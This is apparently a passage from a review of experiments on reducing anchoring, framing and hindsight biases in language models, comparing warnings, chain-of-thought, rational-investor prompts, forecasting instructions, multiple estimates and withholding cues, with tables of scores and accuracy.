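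| Instruction | Mean score, no metadata | Mean score, with metadata | Shift | Change in score per point of prior score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

Neither instruction reduced the total shift. Chain-of-thought prompting increased it by about half and nearly doubled the influence of the prior score's size. The warning removed that influence, so a prior score of 3.9 had no more effect than one of 1.0. But the metadata still lowered the score by almost half a point. Something other than the prior score's size must have caused that drop, perhaps the information that an earlier attempt had failed.

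The warning made the judge more generous in general. It raised the score from 3.82 to 4.04, just over the pass mark of 4, when the prompt included metadata, but it also raised the score by a quarter of a point when there was no metadata to disregard. Someone who looked only at the prompts with metadata might therefore wrongly conclude that the warning had removed half of the metadata's effect.

The same instructions worked better on the compliance data, where GPT-4.1 re-examined 441 items that another model had already classified. Every label GPT-4.1 was shown was wrong. The table shows how many items it got right, calculated from the published percentages.

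| Instruction | 222 items first classified wrongly, label withheld | Same items, label shown | 219 items first classified correctly, label withheld | Same items, wrong label shown | All 441, label withheld | All 441, wrong label shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 25 | 167 | 150 | 215 | 175 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 82 | 50 | 149 | 137 | 231 | 187 |
| Warning | 66 | 50 | 163 | 163 | 229 | 213 |

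On the 219 items, a wrong label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 7.8 percentage points with no instruction and caused no net loss with the warning. The warning very probably helped, but the size of the improvement is uncertain (95 per cent interval 1.8 to 13.7 points). Even with the warning, 7 of the model's 163 correct answers switched to the wrong label, compared with 17 of 167 without it.

On the same 219 items, the wrong label lowered accuracy by 5.5 points with chain-of-thought prompting and by 7.8 points with no instruction, a difference that chance could explain. But chain-of-thought prompting was less accurate than no instruction both with and without the wrong label, so a smaller shift doesn't necessarily mean better answers. Chain-of-thought prompting was best at finding the first classifier's mistakes, but only when the prompt left out that classifier's label.

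Under every instruction, GPT-4.1 got more items right overall without the label. Even with the warning, it got 213 items right when shown the labels, only about as many as with the plain prompt and no labels. The table also can't show how much the warning would reduce accuracy in ordinary use, when many of the labels are right and a model that follows the warning doesn't benefit from them.

### What a warning tells the model

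Researchers report mixed results for awareness prompts, which tell the model about a bias before it answers. Sumita and colleagues found them effective in a survey of six biases, according to Kapetanovic and colleagues. In Bose's experiments, naming the effect hardly changed anchoring. Takenami and colleagues tested a warning about the seller's tactic in negotiations. It halved the losses of two buyer models and eliminated QwQ's, but helped GPT-4o only a little.

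The content of the warning may explain some of this. The negotiation warning was about a particular tactic by a seller with an obvious motive, and it left the buyer free to use any other number. A warning that only names a psychological effect doesn't identify which number the model should distrust.

### Asking for rational decisions

A more general approach is to ask the model to be rational. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research. They put 16 questions from experiments on human biases to each of 12 models from 2023 and 2024, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

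One of these is a framing problem about money. In the first scenario, you have been given $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In the second, you have been given $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both scenarios, you end up with $1,500 if you take the certain option, and have an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000 if you gamble. Most people take the certain option in the first and the gamble in the second.

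Bini and colleagues tested a single sentence that asked the model to think of itself as a rational investor using expected utility, the theory that a decision maker should weight the value of each final outcome by its probability. The share of rational answers, averaged over the 12 models, rose by 4.3 per cent on the six questions about preferences and 3.3 per cent on the ten about beliefs. These figures appear to be percentage points, as in the study's other regressions. The second is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Bini and colleagues call the improvement modest, which seems right for a change in about one answer in 25.

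It's also unclear how much of that gain is a reduction in framing effects. The sentence names the study's scoring standard, which is stricter than consistency. In the money problem, an answer counts as rational only if the model takes the certain option both times. A model that always gambles is equally unaffected by the wording, but its answers don't count as rational. The sentence could therefore raise the score by making models more cautious. A different sentence, asking the model to think of itself as a real-world retail investor, lowered rational answers on the preference questions by 3.9 per cent.

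Longer instructions did no better. On three of the questions, Bini and colleagues added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility, which didn't help. They also tried a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings about human choice, followed by an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described. This reduced rational answers by about 29 per cent and increased human-like ones by about 20 per cent.

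They suggest that the extra information overloaded the models. But a description of how people choose also gives a model a pattern to reproduce, regardless of the instruction in the final sentence. Testing a summary of the same length on an unrelated subject would help separate these explanations.

Accurate information about the task can also make a model's answers worse. Three large models forecast the next value of a random series fairly well when the prompt described the process only as stable. When the prompt described the process more exactly, they overestimated how strongly each value depended on the one before.

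### Instructions for forecasters

The largest comparison of instructions comes from forecasting. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 variations on a plain prompt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The 100 yes-no questions resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The table shows some of the changes in the Brier score relative to the plain prompt, where a negative change is an improvement.

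| Instruction | Change in Brier score | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Say how often the event would occur in 100 similar cases | −0.014 | .774 |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events | −0.011 | .774 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 | .774 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 | .997 |
| Avoid the influence of initial values | +0.001 | .997 |
| Update a prior probability with Bayes' rule | +0.030 | below .001 |
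| Propose five answers and select the best | +0.033 | below .001 |

The warning against initial values made no detectable difference to accuracy. The estimated effect has a standard error of about 0.0055, so the data are compatible with a change of up to roughly 0.01 in either direction. The questions contained no planted anchors, so the warning may have had little to correct, and the result doesn't show whether the warning would protect a model from a misleading number.

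The warning's one visible effect was to bring forecasts closer to 50 per cent than any other prompt did. They were 11.9 points away on average, compared with 13.4 under the plain prompt. A general warning may just make a model's forecasts less confident.

Instructing a model to start from a historical frequency is the opposite of warning it against an anchor, because the model has to find an anchor and adjust from it. The improvement was significant in a simpler analysis but not in the main one, which allowed for differences between questions and models. If the improvement is real, a relevant starting point may help a forecaster more than a warning about starting points.

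In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 18 longer prompts and added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. No prompt reliably improved accuracy. A prompt written by experienced human forecasters worsened the Brier score by 0.023.

### Asking for several estimates

Averaging several estimates from the same person sometimes gives a more accurate answer. Jhang tried a version of this with models, asking for five estimates with weights that add up to 1 and taking the weighted average. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol gave probabilities of 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 per cent with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted average is 1.925 per cent, almost the same as the 2 per cent it gave when asked for one answer. The model generates each estimate with the earlier ones in its context, so the five aren't independent and their errors may not cancel.

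The effect on anchoring differed between models. With anchors from the random-number generator, Qwen3-8B's average anchoring index fell from 0.946 to 0.338, while gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.039 to 0.197. Neither change is reliable because both models' first indices were so uncertain. Averaging five estimates might also make Qwen3-8B's answers less erratic without making the model less prone to anchoring. The only planned test of whether the format changed anchoring, on Claude Sonnet 5.5, found no significant difference.

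Jhang then tested asking for weights separately from using them. Four models, including Qwen3-8B and the much larger Nemotron 3.5, answered two kinds of problem that have exact solutions. In the Bayesian problems, the models had to work out how evidence should change a probability. The framing problems came in pairs that gave the same facts, once in positive terms and once in negative terms. All figures in the table are in percentage points.

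| Form of answer | Error, Bayesian problems | Error, framing problems | Gap between the two framings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Step-by-step arithmetic, then one estimate | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Five estimates without weights | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Five estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking for weights raised the three measures by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 points. A plain average of the same five estimates gave almost identical errors, so the weighted averaging didn't cause the increase. The request must have changed the estimates themselves, though the experiment doesn't show how.

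Asking for five estimates without weights nearly eliminated the framing gap but increased the Bayesian errors by half. Asking for step-by-step arithmetic worked best on both kinds of problem, as one would expect when a model can solve them by calculation. It is less useful to someone who wants an estimate of a fair price.

The measures conflicted even more sharply in another experiment, where Jhang asked for answers to Bayesian problems on scales from 0 to 13 or 0 to 15 instead of 0 to 100. When the problems stated percentages, the share of responses that repeated one of them fell from 31 per cent to between 1 and 2 per cent. But the average error rose by 6.8 points on both scales.

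A model that has to answer on a scale from 0 to 13 can't repeat "85" without going outside the scale. But when Jhang converted the answers to percentages and counted near matches, the scales did not differ significantly. The new scale removed the visible sign of copying, and the answers were worse.

### Supplying figures from several sides

Lou and Sun recommend collecting hints from several angles so that no single one dominates. To test this, they gave GPT-4 both experts' predictions at once. On 8 of the 12 questions, its average answer was close to the one it had given with neither prediction. On the Ottawa weather question, for instance, the experts predicted 60 and 76°F, and GPT-4 answered 68.5 with both predictions and 68 with neither.

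On the other four questions, the answers stayed far from the benchmark, at 10 instead of 6 in one case and 22 instead of 16 in another. Lou and Sun explain that the method works when the two predictions fall on opposite sides of the model's own answer.

Their figures suggest that GPT-4 was roughly averaging the experts. In the case where it answered 10 with both predictions, it had answered 9 with one expert's prediction and 11.7 with the other's under chain-of-thought prompting, which gives a midpoint of 10.35. On all four failed questions, the answer with both predictions was within 5 per cent of the midpoint between the two single-prediction answers. The anchors still affected its answers, and on the eight successful questions their effects may have cancelled out. A user would have to know roughly what the model would answer without anchors to choose two that cancel out.

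GPT-4's benchmark answer of 68 repeated the previous Sunday's temperature, so an answer that returns to 68 is free of the experts' influence but could still be wrong.

Gathering figures from several independent sources is still a good idea, because their errors partly cancel. This improves the evidence in the prompt, but the model remains as susceptible to anchoring as before.

### Leaving the cue out

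An instruction to disregard a number leaves the number in the prompt, and the model still computes its answer from the whole prompt. To follow the instruction, the model would have to produce the answer it would have given without the number. Removing the number from the prompt makes that correction unnecessary.

Jhang tested a similar task with outcomes instead of anchors. Models estimated how likely an outcome was in 90 everyday situations, either without knowing what had happened or after being told what had happened and instructed to ignore it. People in such experiments usually overestimate the probability of the known outcome. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at both effort settings instead gave it a lower probability than when they didn't know what had happened.

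Removing the instruction raised Claude's estimates by 3.9 points and those of Gemini at high effort by 0.9, but didn't restore the answers the models gave when they hadn't seen the outcome. Most of the shortfall in Gemini at high effort remained, so something else must also have contributed to it.

Leaving a stored score or an attempt number out of the prompt works well, and Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend it whenever the system allows. This can't remove a frame, because every question has to be worded somehow. A user can instead ask for the chance of success in one conversation and the chance of failure in another, then average the two implied chances of success. This cancels a constant bias towards whichever outcome the question names, although Paleka and colleagues found that making forecasts consistent didn't reliably make them more accurate.

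The anchoring number can't always be removed from the prompt. A model that negotiates a price, for example, has to see the seller's offer. The operator can first have the model value the item in a separate conversation that leaves out the offer, then include that valuation in the negotiation prompt. The valuation may also act as an anchor, although the seller didn't choose it.

Withholding a cue can also remove useful evidence. GPT-4 and Claude 2 forecast more accurately after they saw the crowd's median forecast, so hiding it would have removed its influence but made their forecasts worse. Some cues are also hard to identify. Software can easily delete a score from a labelled field, but somebody has to decide whether a figure in the middle of an email is evidence before software deletes it.
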